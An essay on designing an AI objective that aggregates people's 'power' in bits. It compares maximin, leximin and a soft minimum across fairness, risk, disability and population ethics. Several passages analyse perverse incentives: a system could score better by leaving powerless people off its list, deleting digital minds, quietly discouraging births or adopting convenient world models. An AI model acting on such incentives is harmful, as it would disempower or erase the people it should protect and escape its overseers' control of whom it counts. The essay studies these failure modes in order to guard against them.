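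In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) described medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they would reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require these procedures. Arrow also argued that if the fortunes of the best-off and worst-off rose together, as Rawls expected, maximin and maximizing the sum would recommend the same policies, so there would be no point in distinguishing them.

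Ethicists often call this the bottomless-pit problem. Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice, prefers "insatiable entitlements". Shoveling earth into a bottomless pit makes no progress, but another doctor, hospital or research project can often help a very sick person slightly. This makes the problem worse than a floor effect, because leximin passes over the least powerful person only if they can't gain anything, and someone who can always gain a little more keeps their priority.

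Stein adds that theories about people's resources do not have this problem. A dollar given to the poorest person always makes them a dollar richer, so the poorest eventually catch up. Power also depends on what people can do with the help they get, so an objective that puts the least powerful first faces bottomless pits that a rule about income would avoid.

A soft minimum limits how much power other people may lose to help the least powerful person. With ξ = 1, the research program would justify halving one other person's options from 1,024 to 512, but not two people's. With ξ = 2, it would justify halving the options of about 700 people.

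But it would be a mistake to solve this by simply helping whoever gains the most. In the early 1990s, Oregon tried to ration health care under Medicaid, a public insurance program, by comparing treatments' costs with their effects on length and quality of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* recounts that capping teeth ranked far above removing an appendix, because the small benefits of many cheap treatments outweighed saving a few lives. Such calculations also tend to put disabled people last, since treating them may cost more or achieve less. Yet ignoring those differences would waste treatment and could also harm disabled patients.

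A moderate soft minimum handles this dilemma fairly well. Suppose a treatment can wake only one of two coma patients. One would have 3 bits afterward because of a disability, and the other would have 10. The sum favors the second patient by a wide margin, and leximin also favors the second, as with Harsanyi's two pneumonia patients.

With ξ = 1, waking the disabled patient lowers the total penalty by 0.875, and waking the other lowers it by 0.999. If the calculation included only these two people and β were 1, the system would choose the disabled patient 47% of the time. This near-indifference, which looked like a defect earlier, works here almost like a fair lottery. Curing the disability would still lower the penalty by another 0.124, by taking the patient from 3 bits to 10. In a paper featured in the University at Buffalo's *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources*, Tyler John, Joseph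 Millum and David Wasserman similarly argue that giving moderate priority to the worse-off in health care avoids discriminating against disabled people.

### Comparing people with their own potential

Another remedy is to compare each person's gain with the most that person could gain:

relative improvement = (*I* − *d*)/(*I*_max − *d*).

Here *d* is the person's power in a reference case, such as the AI system doing nothing, and *I*_max is the most power they could have if the system served only them. The objective is to maximize the lowest of these ratios.

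*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) developed this objective for statistical models that make predictions about several groups, not for human power. In one example, a model predicts North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages. Non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain from such a model as white workers. A standard method, which minimizes the largest gap between any group's result and its own best possible result, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, which is worse than predicting the same income for everyone. Maximizing the lowest of these percentages gave both groups 57%.

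For two groups, this rule matches a solution to bargaining problems that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. It is the only solution with four properties:

- It leaves no improvement unused that would cost nobody anything.
- It treats the parties alike.
- It does not depend on the units in which each party's gains are measured.
- New options never hurt one party if they leave the other's best possible result unchanged.

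No solution satisfies all four properties when there are more than two parties, so Han and colleagues use a leximin version that satisfies a weaker form of the last one.

Applied to power, the ratio solves a problem that leximin has with lists of goals. If a list splits each of Ana's goals into eight versions, *I*, *d* and *I*_max all rise by 3 bits and the ratio stays the same. The rule also protects people from disempowerment, because doing nothing gives everyone a ratio of 0, and a policy that pushed somebody below their reference level would score worse.

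It also limits how much other people lose when the least powerful person gains little from a lot of help. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1 bit of power, and all of an AI system's help would give either Ana 1 more bit or Ben 9 more. Smaller shares of the help give proportionally smaller gains.

| Rule | Ana's share of the help | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| Relative improvement | 50% | 1.5 | 5.5 |
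| Leximin | 90% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Gains here are proportional to help, so relative improvement gives everyone an equal share of the help. Someone who gains almost nothing from help can't use up more than that share.

The rule's moral drawback is that people with the least potential may gain the least power. Ana and Ben started out equal, yet Ana gets half a bit and Ben gets 4.5, which is perfectly fair under the rule. The rule also gives no priority to people who are badly off, so someone who could rise from 2 bits to 4 has the same claim as someone who could rise from 9 to 11.

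A person's potential depends on their surroundings as well as their body and mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) notes that almost all writers on disability now trace people's limitations partly to their surroundings. If an AI system calculated Ana's potential on the assumption that a building will never have a ramp, a trivial gain could look like complete success. If it kept recalculating her potential, it could raise her ratio by closing off things she might otherwise have achieved.

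For Dan, the ratio is 0/0. Han and colleagues assume that every group can gain something, so their method doesn't cover his case. Leaving him out would remove the floor effect, but the same rule would also leave out anyone who already has as much power as the system could give them. In the earlier hallway example, the bystander had 5 bits if the assistant waited, which was the most they could have. If the bystander were left out, the assistant would go back to blocking the hallway.

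Ratios are also unreliable for people with very little potential, because a small error in the estimates can change their ratios greatly. Han and colleagues' guarantee against such errors weakens as the smallest potential shrinks, and it holds only if the errors are below a quarter of that potential.

### Drawing a line, or appointing a guardian

An AI system could also leave out everyone below some minimum capacity for choice. Without Dan's penalty, halving the others' total would again be worth a full bit. But the system would have no reason to protect Dan if it turned out that he could recover.

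People just above the line would be in danger as well. With ξ = 1, someone with half a bit of power has a penalty of about 0.71. If they fell below the line and dropped out of the sum, the total would fall by 0.71, and the system would treat their loss as a big improvement. (Deaths raise the same difficulty.)

Somebody would also have to decide who cannot be helped. *Disability and Health Care Rationing* cites evidence that health professionals and the public rate disabled people's quality of life lower than disabled people do themselves. Stein recounts that Nussbaum considered a lower standard for people with severe disabilities but rejected it as "an easy way of getting off the hook".

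It seems better to keep counting everyone, but subtract from each person's penalty the lowest penalty that person would have under any available policy. This lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the soft minimum's ranking doesn't change when outcomes are certain. Dan's penalty falls to zero, and halving the others' total is again worth at least a full bit. If a treatment for Dan became available, his penalty would count again to the extent that the treatment could reduce it. This method would need testing, since small errors could matter a lot once the remaining penalties are small.

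Nussbaum suggests using a guardian to provide a capability to people who can't exercise it themselves. An AI system could estimate how likely each of Dan's possible goals would be to succeed if a guardian pursued it for him. This makes some sense if Dan left clear wishes. But if his guardian can choose among eight arrangements for his care, the calculation credits Dan with 3 bits of power that only the guardian can use. A leximin system would then put the guardian's options ahead of other people's, however powerful the guardian already was.

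The risk is greater for someone who could make some decisions with support, because their measured power might not fall if a guardian took over those decisions. An AI system should therefore count only the choices people can make themselves, and protect Dan's care and comfort by a separate rule.

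## Should the AI equalize people's chances or the final results?

An AI system usually has to act before it knows the outcome. Suppose it can either give Ana and Ben 0.9 bits of power each for certain, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 4 bits and which gets 0. The coin toss gives them equal chances, but it always leaves one of them with no choice.

Maximin can apply here in two ways. Ex ante maximin looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome: it maximizes the lowest expected power. Ex post maximin looks at the results: it finds the lowest power in each possible outcome and maximizes the expected value of that number. If *I*ₕ is person *h*'s power, the scores are

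ex ante: minₕ 𝔼[*I*ₕ]  ex post: 𝔼[minₕ *I*ₕ].

| Option | Ana's expected power | Ben's expected power | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 bits each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An ex ante system tosses the coin and an ex post system doesn't.

The ex post score can never exceed the ex ante score, and equal chances can be easier to deliver than equal results. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to put a shared facility when people may lie about where they live. If everyone lives along one road, picking one of the two outermost homes at random gives the best possible ex ante result, and nobody expects to gain by lying. Under the ex post standard, no lie-proof method can guarantee that the farthest person's distance from the facility is less than 1.5 times the ideal.

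### Is a fair chance worth anything?

The theoretical debate starts from a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. Fleurbaey (2009) explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that a ranking that maximizes expected social welfare and also respects everybody's expected utility has to be a weighted sum of utilities. Anyone who cares about how utility is distributed must therefore give up either maximizing expected social welfare, as ex ante rules do, or respecting everybody's expected utility, as ex post rules do.

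The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's first requirement in 1967. Consider three ways of handing out power, where heads and tails are equally likely:

| Method | Heads: Ana, Ben | Tails: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Name Ana | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Toss for it | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Shared luck | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

The sum ranks all three methods equally. Diamond thought tossing a coin was better than naming Ana, because it gives Ben a chance. An ex post rule ranks these two methods equally, since one person ends up with 4 bits and the other with 0 either way. An ex ante rule distinguishes them, but it doesn't distinguish the second method from the third, which leaves Ana and Ben equal. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that this second difference seems to matter too.

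Broome's own remedy was to count fairness as part of each person's good, so that losing a fair draw is less bad than being passed over. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, doubts that the draw itself adds anything. If a device already has the winner's name written on it, an impartial judge doesn't care whether the name is Ana's or Ben's, so it shouldn't matter if the name is unreadable. A coin about to land is much like a device with an unreadable name.

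That seems right about the result, but Ben may still have a complaint if the system just names Ana. A toss also guards against favoritism, which Broome thought might be its only merit. That merit is considerable for an AI system, because outsiders can watch a coin toss but may be unable to check why the system picked Ana.

Societies accept some policies that equalize only chances. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the example of randomized medical trials, in which similar patients get different treatments. But medical ethics allows such trials only when nobody knows which treatment is better. In the coin case, there is no doubt about which side it is better to be on.

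### Tossing again

Suppose the system tosses the coin and Ana wins. Before it hands anything over, it applies ex ante maximin again. Ana now expects 4 bits and Ben expects 0, so the score is 0. Another toss would bring the score back to 2, so the system tosses again. It has the same reason to do so after every toss.

The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed solving this by computing everyone's expectations at one relevant time and then sticking to the plan. This works for a single prize. A system that runs for years would have to keep a record of every earlier lottery and decide the date from which to measure each person's expectations, and neither seems easy to justify to somebody who keeps losing.

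Fleurbaey's main objection to ex ante rules is that they can overlook a worsening of the distribution that is certain to happen. In his example, the climate changes in one of two equally likely ways. Either people near the poles gain and people in the tropics lose, or the reverse. Both scenarios leave a much worse distribution than no change at all, but nobody's expected utility falls, so an ex ante rule counts the change as harmless.

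The same thing happens with power. Suppose everyone on Earth has 4 bits, and an AI system could hold a lottery that gives half of humanity 9 bits and leaves the other half with 0. The lottery raises everyone's expected power to 4.5 bits, so it is better under ex ante maximin. About four billion people are certain to end up with no choices, but this doesn't affect the ranking because nobody knows beforehand who they will be. That is a nearly decisive objection to using the rule in a system that is supposed to prevent disempowerment.

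### Refusing a gamble that everyone prefers

Ex post maximin has the opposite problem. In the opening example, the toss gives Ana and Ben 2 expected bits of power each, compared with 0.9 without it. If they care about expected power, they both prefer the toss, but the system refuses it.

Fleurbaey defends the refusal. Ana and Ben agree only because neither knows how the coin will land. If they knew, the loser would want the certain 0.9 bits. The system can't predict who will lose, but one of them is sure to regret agreeing. Fleurbaey thinks the system should give priority to the informed preference of the person who will be worse off.

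This is a good reply when the system is dividing things up for people it can't consult, but it is weaker when the system can consult Ana and Ben. People have some claim to take risks with their own prospects, though Fleurbaey leaves a full account of that claim to other work. The system could also ask Ana and Ben to choose between the toss and the certain option.

The defense doesn't cover shared luck, where Ana and Ben win or lose together, so there is no future loser to protect from a winner. Many ex post rules reject these gambles too. A rule that applies a concave function to each person's utility, adds the results and takes the expected value is more cautious than the people it covers, even when they all share the same fate. Fleurbaey's remedy is to find, for each possible outcome, the equal level for everybody that would be exactly as good, and then maximize the expected value of that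 level. Ex post maximin is one such rule, and it scores shared luck at 2 bits, the same as each person's expectation.

Another response is to mix the two scores. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, models a person who cares about both equal chances and equal outcomes, like someone who finds one Super Bowl ticket and has a brother who is also a fan. In one experiment that Saito cites, 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross or let chance decide, and a quarter of them chose to let chance decide. Saito's model is about a partly self-interested individual, but the formula carries over to maximin:

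score = δ × (ex ante score) + (1 − δ) × (ex post score).

For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, shared luck scores 2, tossing for it scores 2δ and naming Ana scores 0. Most people find this ranking natural. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both rules, and they do here. With δ = ½, the toss scores 1, so the system prefers it to a certain 0.9 bits each, but would then toss again. If the certain option were 1.1 bits each, the system would refuse a toss that both people prefer.

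### Heitzig and Potham's two orders

Heitzig and Potham have to combine power across people, moments and possible futures, and the result depends on the order. Their main formula combines power across people first, then across time, then across possible futures, which makes it an ex post rule. An appendix gives an alternative that first summarizes each person's uncertain lifetime power in one number and then combines these numbers across people. This is an ex ante rule with built-in risk aversion.

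Besides the inequality-aversion parameter ξ, both use η, which sets how strongly the system avoids uneven power over time, and ρ, which sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. If the choice affects only one moment, η and ρ matter only through their product, and the formulas reduce to

main order: −log₂ 𝔼[(Σₕ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ))^(ηρ)]

alternative order: −log₂ Σₕ (𝔼[2^(−ηρ*I*ₕ)])^ξ.

With ξ = 1 and ηρ = 1, both exponents outside the parentheses disappear. Each formula then adds up penalties of 2^(−*I*ₕ) and averages over outcomes, and the order doesn't matter. With ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1, the two orders give different results for the coin.

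| Setting | Order | 0.9 bits each | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 1, ηρ = 1 | both | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| ξ = 2, ηρ = 1 | main | 0.80 | −0.006 |
| ξ = 2, ηρ = 1 | alternative | 0.80 | 0.825 |

In the main order, the total penalty after the toss is 1 + 2⁻⁸, or about 1.004, whoever wins. In the alternative order, each person's average penalty is (1 + 1/16)/2, or about 0.53. Squaring each person's average and adding the two squares gives a total of only about 0.56.

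Heitzig and Potham call their reasons for the main order mostly pragmatic, and they make no argument about fair chances. This order gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning or as a limit on what the system may do. They also note that it is more common in climate economics, while philosophers of welfare tend to aggregate over each person's life first.

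However, there are good moral reasons to choose the main order. The alternative order depends only on the present state, so it has the problem of repeated tosses. Once Ana has won, accepting the result scores −0.006 and tossing again scores 0.825. The alternative order also lets the system leave more people powerless if it chooses them by lot. Suppose everyone has 6 bits, ξ = 2 and ηρ = 1. If the gains to the others are large enough, the alternative order allows just under 1 person in 4,096 to fall to 0 bits when the system knows who they will be. If the system picks them at random, the limit rises to 1 in 64, or about 125 million people worldwide. Under the main order, the limit is 1 in 4,096 in both cases.

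The alternative's one advantage is how it handles taking turns. If Ana has 4 bits on odd days, Ben has 4 on even days, and each has 0 otherwise, the comparison with a steady 0.9 bits comes out as it does for the coin. The main order ranks taking turns below the steady 0.9 bits because somebody is powerless every day, while the alternative ranks it slightly above. For sharing a car, the alternative's ranking seems more reasonable.

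The main order also takes chances into account to some extent, because they enter into individual power. While the coin is in the air, Ana and Ben each have an even chance of getting 16 options. With ζ = 2, these contribute 16 × ¼ = 4, which is about 2 bits each if we leave out discounting and any goal that is already fulfilled. If the system had named Ana instead, she would have 4 bits and Ben 0. So until the coin lands, the main order favors a toss, as Diamond did.

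It also gives the system a reason to keep people waiting. Fleurbaey accepts a similar conclusion about welfare, since a longer period of hope makes the loser's life go better. That reasoning is less convincing for power, because nobody can use an option they may or may not get next year.

### Losing together or losing alone

With ηρ = 1, the main order is ex post in a rather thin sense. It adds up each person's expected penalty, so it can't distinguish tossing for it from shared luck. Other values of ηρ make a difference, as this table shows for ξ = 2. (Scores are comparable only within a row.)

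| ηρ | 0.9 bits each | One gets 4, the other 0 | Both get 4 or both get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.40 | −0.003 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −0.011 | −1.00 |

When ηρ is above 1, the system prefers the certainty that one person loses power to an even chance that both or neither do. Writers on public risk call this catastrophe avoidance. A system that forecasts power over the long run already accounts for the fact that people who still have power could help others recover it, and that nobody could if everyone lost power at once. That effect is therefore not a further reason for catastrophe avoidance. Fleurbaey makes the same point about deaths that prevent later generations from existing, and otherwise thinks the appeal of catastrophe avoidance is probably an illusion. Most of us would prefer an even chance that both people gain to the certainty that only one does,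 and we should treat losses the same way.

### When nobody knows who is worst off

So far the uncertainty has come from a coin, but the system may also be unsure who is already in trouble. Suppose one household in a thousand has 0 bits of power, the rest have 10, and the system can't tell which is which. Every household's expected power is 9.99 bits, so that is the ex ante score. The ex post score is 0. If the system then learns which household has 0 bits, the ex ante score also drops to 0, although no household's power has changed. Under an ex ante rule, the system is therefore bad at noticing people it can't identify, who are often the people with the least power.

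Knowing who will be harmed can also distort priorities. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will spend far more to rescue an identified victim than to prevent a larger number of future deaths. Suppose one known person will fall from 10 bits to 0 unless the system steps in, and 1,000 others each have an independent 1% risk of the same fall. The system can either rescue that person or remove the risk for the 1,000, which would save ten people on average.

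Ex ante maximin chooses the rescue because the known victim has the worst prospects. More surprisingly, ex post maximin does too. Without the rescue, somebody is sure to have 0 bits, so the score is 0. With it, there is about a 1 in 23,000 chance that nobody falls to 0 bits, which raises the score to 0.0004. Fleurbaey describes this effect and takes it as a sign that an egalitarian ex post rule can make sense of the urge to rescue. Here it seems more like another case of hypersensitivity, because a tiny gain in the score outweighs nine people.

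Under the soft minimum's main order, the AI chooses prevention. With ξ = 2 and ηρ = 1, the expected total penalty is about 1 with prevention and about 10 with the rescue. Under the alternative order with the same values, it chooses the rescue.

### The worst-off person and the worst possible world

Rawls insisted on separating maximin over people from maximin over possible worlds. Only the second ignores how likely each outcome is. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) shows why the two are easy to confuse. Behind a veil of ignorance, you could turn out to be anyone, so unlimited risk aversion means giving priority to the worst-off person.

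One can also apply both at once. Fleurbaey mentions a "doubly maximin" rule that ranks options by the lowest power anyone has in any possible outcome. A system following it would keep everyone at 1 bit rather than raise them all to 10 bits if doing so carried a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving one person with 0.

Under uncertainty, raising ξ in Heitzig and Potham's main order while holding ηρ fixed makes the worst possible outcome dominate the average. The ranking therefore approaches this extreme rule, doubly maximin, instead of ex post maximin. Even at the moderate setting of ξ = 4 and ηρ = 1, the system would refuse to raise Ana from 5 certain bits to 20 (from 32 options to about a million) if she had a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with 0 bits. Harsanyi's job-seeker refuses to fly to Chicago for the same reason. The alternative order accepts the risk at the same setting, because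 there ξ governs only inequality between people.

A partial fix within the main order is to keep ρ = 1 and set η = 1/ξ, so that η falls as ξ rises. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow this, and the system can still compute its long-term score one step at a time, which requires ρ = 1. The system's caution then no longer depends on ξ when everyone shares the same luck. For example, in the row for ηρ = ½ in the table above, the system takes the shared gamble and refuses the one that is sure to leave somebody with 0 bits.

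The fix works less well for risks that only one person takes. With ξ = 2 and η = ½, an even chance of 4 bits or 0 is worth as much to Ana as a certain 0.91 bits if she is the only person. If the population also includes Dan, the same chance is worth only 0.56 bits, even though Dan has 0 bits whatever happens.

Fleurbaey proves that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose a rule never ranks an option higher if it would be worse in every possible outcome. Suppose it also lets any group take a risk that its members share equally, if they all expect to gain and nobody else is affected. Such a rule must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, with no extra concern for the worst-off. Fleurbaey worried that the living might have to consider the welfare of the dead before taking a risk.

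## Does the rule discourage the creation of new people?

The options considered so far have all involved the same people. An AI system that affects housing, medicine or childcare also affects how many people are born and how long they live, and worst-off-first rules can lead to alarming choices about both.

Suppose eight people have 3 bits of power each, and one of them has a baby. A newborn can attain almost nothing, so the lowest power falls from 3 bits to 0. Maximin ranks the birth as a disaster, although nobody has lost anything. It can also rank a death as an improvement. If Ana has 1 bit, Ben 6 and Chloe 9, Ana's death raises the lowest power from 1 bit to 6. (In a population of billions, somebody is always a newborn. The lowest power is then always close to 0, and strict maximin ignores births along with almost everything else, as it does when the population includes Dan.)

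A baby's measured power depends on how heavily the measure discounts the future. Suppose a baby will be able to attain any of eight goals in 20 years' time, and the present state of the world already fulfils one more. The formula that Heitzig and Potham propose gives the baby about 2.7 bits of power with a discount of 1% a year, and almost 0 with a discount of 20% a year.

The problem remains over longer time horizons, because new people also need resources. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) models two generations that share a natural resource. Whatever the first generation leaves may regrow, and technology may improve before the second generation uses it. Maximin gives everyone in both generations the same consumption. If each unit left over provides two units later and the generations are the same size, everyone gets two-thirds of what the first generation could have had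 by using the whole resource itself. Unless the rule gives extra weight to larger populations, the best size for the second generation is therefore zero. A rule that maximizes average wellbeing can favor having a second generation if productivity grows fast enough.

### Why every extra person lowers the score

The soft minimum has a more general bias against new people. With ξ = 1, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−*I*), so eight people with 3 bits each have a total penalty of 8 × ⅛ = 1, and *P* = 0. The last column of the table shows the result of dividing the total penalty by the number of people before taking the logarithm.

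| Ninth person | Lowest power | *P* | *P* with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 bits | 0 | −1 | 2.17 |
| 3 bits | 3 | −0.17 | 3 |
| 10 bits | 3 | −0.001 | 3.17 |

*P* falls however powerful the ninth person is, as long as their power is limited. Under axiom P4, adding a person with unlimited power leaves *P* unchanged, and *P* rises with each person's power, so adding anyone with less must lower it. Heitzig and Potham wanted the most powerful people to have very little weight, and the effect on births is a by-product. They define *P* for a fixed set of people, so they never use it to compare groups of different sizes. They also warn that population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people, is likely to cause difficulties in very large settings.

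If nobody exists, the total penalty is zero and *P* is infinite, so the formula ranks an empty world above every other. Christoph Fehige accepted a similar conclusion about unfulfilled preferences, writing that "nothing can be better than an empty world". Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, interprets this view as requiring a new life to be perfect to avoid making things worse, and finds that hard to accept. P4 sets the same standard for a new person's power.

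A parallel axiom for time lowers the score of long futures. The long-term score adds a penalty for each future step until the model reaches a final state. If η = ρ = 1, the discount is 1% per step, and eight people keep 3 bits of power each indefinitely, their discounted penalties total 100. If all eight die at the next step and the model ends there, the total is about 8.9, even if the dead count as having 0 bits, so extinction scores better. To avoid this, a designer would have to model extinction as a state that continues, which raises its total to 793.

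Averaging removes the bias against extra people as such, because a newcomer with more than 3 bits now raises the score, but it can still discourage births. Suppose a child has 0 bits for 18 years and unlimited power for the next 62, while the other eight people keep 3 bits throughout. The child's average penalty is 18/80, or 0.225, and the others' is 0.125, so the birth worsens the long-run average. Under averaging, removing people with little power also raises the score, and one person with 3.1 bits scores higher than eight billion with 3. Zuber notes that a maximin rule that Walter Bossert proposed in 1990 has the same kind of implication.

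### Leximin for groups of different sizes

Leximin compares two sorted lists place by place, but this doesn't settle what to do when one list is longer. *Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) studies a solution called critical-level leximin. *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (Kamaga, 2017) defines it as adding imaginary people at a fixed critical level to the shorter list until the lists are equally long, and then applying leximin.

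Suppose the critical level is 2 bits. Before comparing the eight people with a group of nine, we add an imaginary person with 2 bits to the eight. The larger group then ranks higher if the real ninth person has 2.5 bits and lower if that person has 1.5 bits. Adding a newborn with 0 bits also makes the larger group rank lower, unless the critical level is 0.

Economists have a reason to want a positive critical level, since Kamaga shows that it lets critical-level leximin avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a sufficiently large population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Adding up everyone's wellbeing leads to this conclusion. But with a positive critical level, adding someone whose life is worth living but below that level counts as a loss, even if it affects nobody else.

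Zuber points out a worse problem. With a critical level of 2 bits, eight billion people with 20 bits each rank below eight billion and one people with 2.01 bits each, because the imaginary person added to the first group has only 2 bits. An AI system following this rule would cut everyone's options from about a million to about four to add one person. Lowering the critical level to 0 makes adding a newborn neutral, but then the larger group ranks higher even if its members have only 0.01 bits each.

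The soft minimum can also have a critical level α. Each person gets a credit of 2^(−ξα), and the system maximizes total credits minus total penalties. This difference can be negative, so the rule no longer takes a logarithm. When outcomes are certain and the population is fixed, these changes don't affect how the system ranks outcomes. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) derived the wider family of rules that includes this one.

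With ξ = 1 and a critical level of 1 bit, it takes about 145 times as many people with 1.01 bits each to outweigh a population with 20 bits each. This is much less extreme than one extra person being enough. But *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* explains that critical-level views cannot avoid certain "sadistic" conclusions, in which adding a few people who are badly off is better than adding many who are better off. With the values above, adding one person with 0 bits is better than adding 14 people with 0.9 bits each, whereas critical-level leximin would add the 14.

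Zuber multiplies the lowest wellbeing by a weight that grows with the size of the population. This avoids the sadistic conclusion, and also the repugnant conclusion if the weight has an upper limit. The weight doesn't help with babies, though, because 0 bits multiplied by any weight is still 0.

A cleverer formula is unlikely to avoid every cost. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions:

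- An equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off.
- If enough people gain a great deal, this can make up for one person's slight loss.
- If enough badly-off people gain, this can make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off.
- For some number of terrible lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

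Leximin violates the second condition even when the population is fixed. Arrhenius calls this a dictatorship of the worst-off. The soft minimum satisfies a version of the second condition for power, but as written it violates the spirit of the fourth, since it ranks adding one person with 0 bits above adding nine people with 3 bits each.

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* describes a way to avoid such theorems by denying that a finite number of slight losses can take someone from a very good life to a very bad one. This does not work for power measured in bits, because a thousand losses of a hundredth of a bit take a person from 10 bits to 0. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies such results to AI and concludes in its subtitle that an advanced AI should not have a utility function. A more modest response is to keep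 an objective for people who already exist and handle births and deaths some other way.

### Four ways to handle births and deaths

**Counting the dead at 0 bits** removes the reward for letting Ana die, because her death raises her penalty from ½ to 1 instead of removing it. But everyone dies eventually, so each birth would lead to a permanent penalty of 1. As the dead accumulated, each would also make the system less responsive to the living, as Dan does. Blackorby and colleagues use an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead, under which a choice that cannot affect the dead should not depend on how well they lived. If people who have not been born also count at 0, the result is a critical level of 0, with the problems described above.

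**Judging whole lives** treats babies like everyone else, since every adult was once a baby. A child with 0 bits for 18 years and 10 bits for the next 62 averages 7.75 bits over a lifetime, so the birth need not lower the minimum. The soft minimum would still fall, because the child adds a penalty. Lifetime averages also hide disempowerment. Someone who has 9 bits for 40 years and then 0 bits for 40 averages 4.5, and so ranks above someone who always has 4. An AI system would then help the person with 4 bits first, even when the other has no choices left. Blackorby and colleagues found that their framework for lifetime wellbeing rules out social discounting, but Heitzig and Potham's long-term score depends on it.

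Fixing the protected population in advance stops births from affecting the score. But if the list contains only the people alive when the system starts, the system has no reason to protect a child born the next day, and after a century it protects almost nobody. The designers could add each child to the list at birth. If the system anticipates these additions, though, it will again count every birth as a loss, and if it doesn't, it will count no harm from plans that leave the next generation with nothing.

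Almost any large policy changes how many children people have, so **an AI told to ignore births** would still affect them, even though this option sounds safest. Broome argues in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that governments should not ignore such effects. Treating births as strictly neutral also leads to a contradiction. Suppose having a child who will have 3 bits is exactly as good as not having the child, and so is having the same child with 5 bits. Then the two births must be equally good, although the child is better off with 5.

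There is still a good case for forbidding the system to steer people's decisions about having children, because under the soft minimum it would not leave those decisions to the parents. Suppose two parents each have 4 bits, one of which comes from being able to choose whether to have a child. Taking that choice away from both adds only ⅛ to the total penalty, while a baby with 0 bits adds 1. The system could discourage births without obvious coercion, for instance by giving fertility clinics a low priority.

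The correction suggested for Dan, which ignores any penalty a person can't avoid, would also help here if the system judged what is avoidable using only policies in which that person is alive. A baby who has 0 bits under all of those policies would then add no penalty, while a preventable death would still count as a loss. This idea is untested, and it doesn't properly handle policies that change which children are born, as policies often do by affecting whom people meet and when they conceive. Suppose one policy leads to children who can have at most 3 bits and another leads to different children who can have 5. Both groups may get the most they could have had. The system would then rank the two policies equally, although the second seems clearly better.

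### Who counts as a person?

Any rule of this kind needs a list of people, and the soft minimum as written rewards a shorter list. If the eight people with 3 bits live alongside Dan, *P* is −1. Declaring that Dan is not a person raises *P* to 0. Helping the other eight could never raise it that far, because Dan's penalty alone is 1. People with severe dementia and refugees who don't appear in any records would be at risk in the same way.

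The system could exclude people without being designed to. Heitzig and Potham worry that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, a kind of wishful thinking. A model that overlooks powerless people would give better scores than an accurate one. With a critical level of 0, the incentive reverses, and the system scores better by counting anything with some power as a person. In either case, a human institution should provide the list of people to count, and the system should be unable to change it.

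Digital minds, such as conscious AI systems or simulated people, would make the list much harder to manage if they counted. One very powerful digital mind would cause little trouble, because the soft minimum gives less weight to people as they gain power. Heitzig and Potham similarly note that their measure avoids "utility monsters", beings whose unlimited utility would dominate a total, because nobody's capability to attain a goal can exceed 1.

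Copying digital minds would cause problems. A million digital minds with 0 bits each add a million to the total penalty, so deleting them improves the soft minimum as written, if deleted minds leave the list. Under leximin, any of these minds that can be helped take priority over every human with more power. A critical level of 0 puts humans at risk. Suppose eight billion people have 3 bits each. Reducing them all to 0 bits and creating eight billion and one digital minds with 3 bits each counts as an improvement under both leximin and the soft minimum with that critical level.

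Counting all copies of a mind as one person would remove the incentive to make more of them. But copies that had lived apart for years would have different memories and could want different things, so at some point each would have a fair claim to be counted separately.

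## Would people give up power to attract the AI's help?

Suppose Ana has 5 bits of power and Ben has 3. An AI system can offer one of them a place in a training program that would add 6 bits. Under maximin, the AI gives the place to Ben, since (5, 9) has a higher minimum than (11, 3).

Ana can change this by making herself worse off. If she quits her job and gives up her apartment, she loses 3 bits, which leaves her with 2 to Ben's 3, and maximin then gives her the place.

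| | Before the help (Ana, Ben) | After the help (Ana, Ben) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps her power | 5, 3 | 5, 9 | 14 |
| Ana throws away 3 bits | 2, 3 | 8, 3 | 11 |

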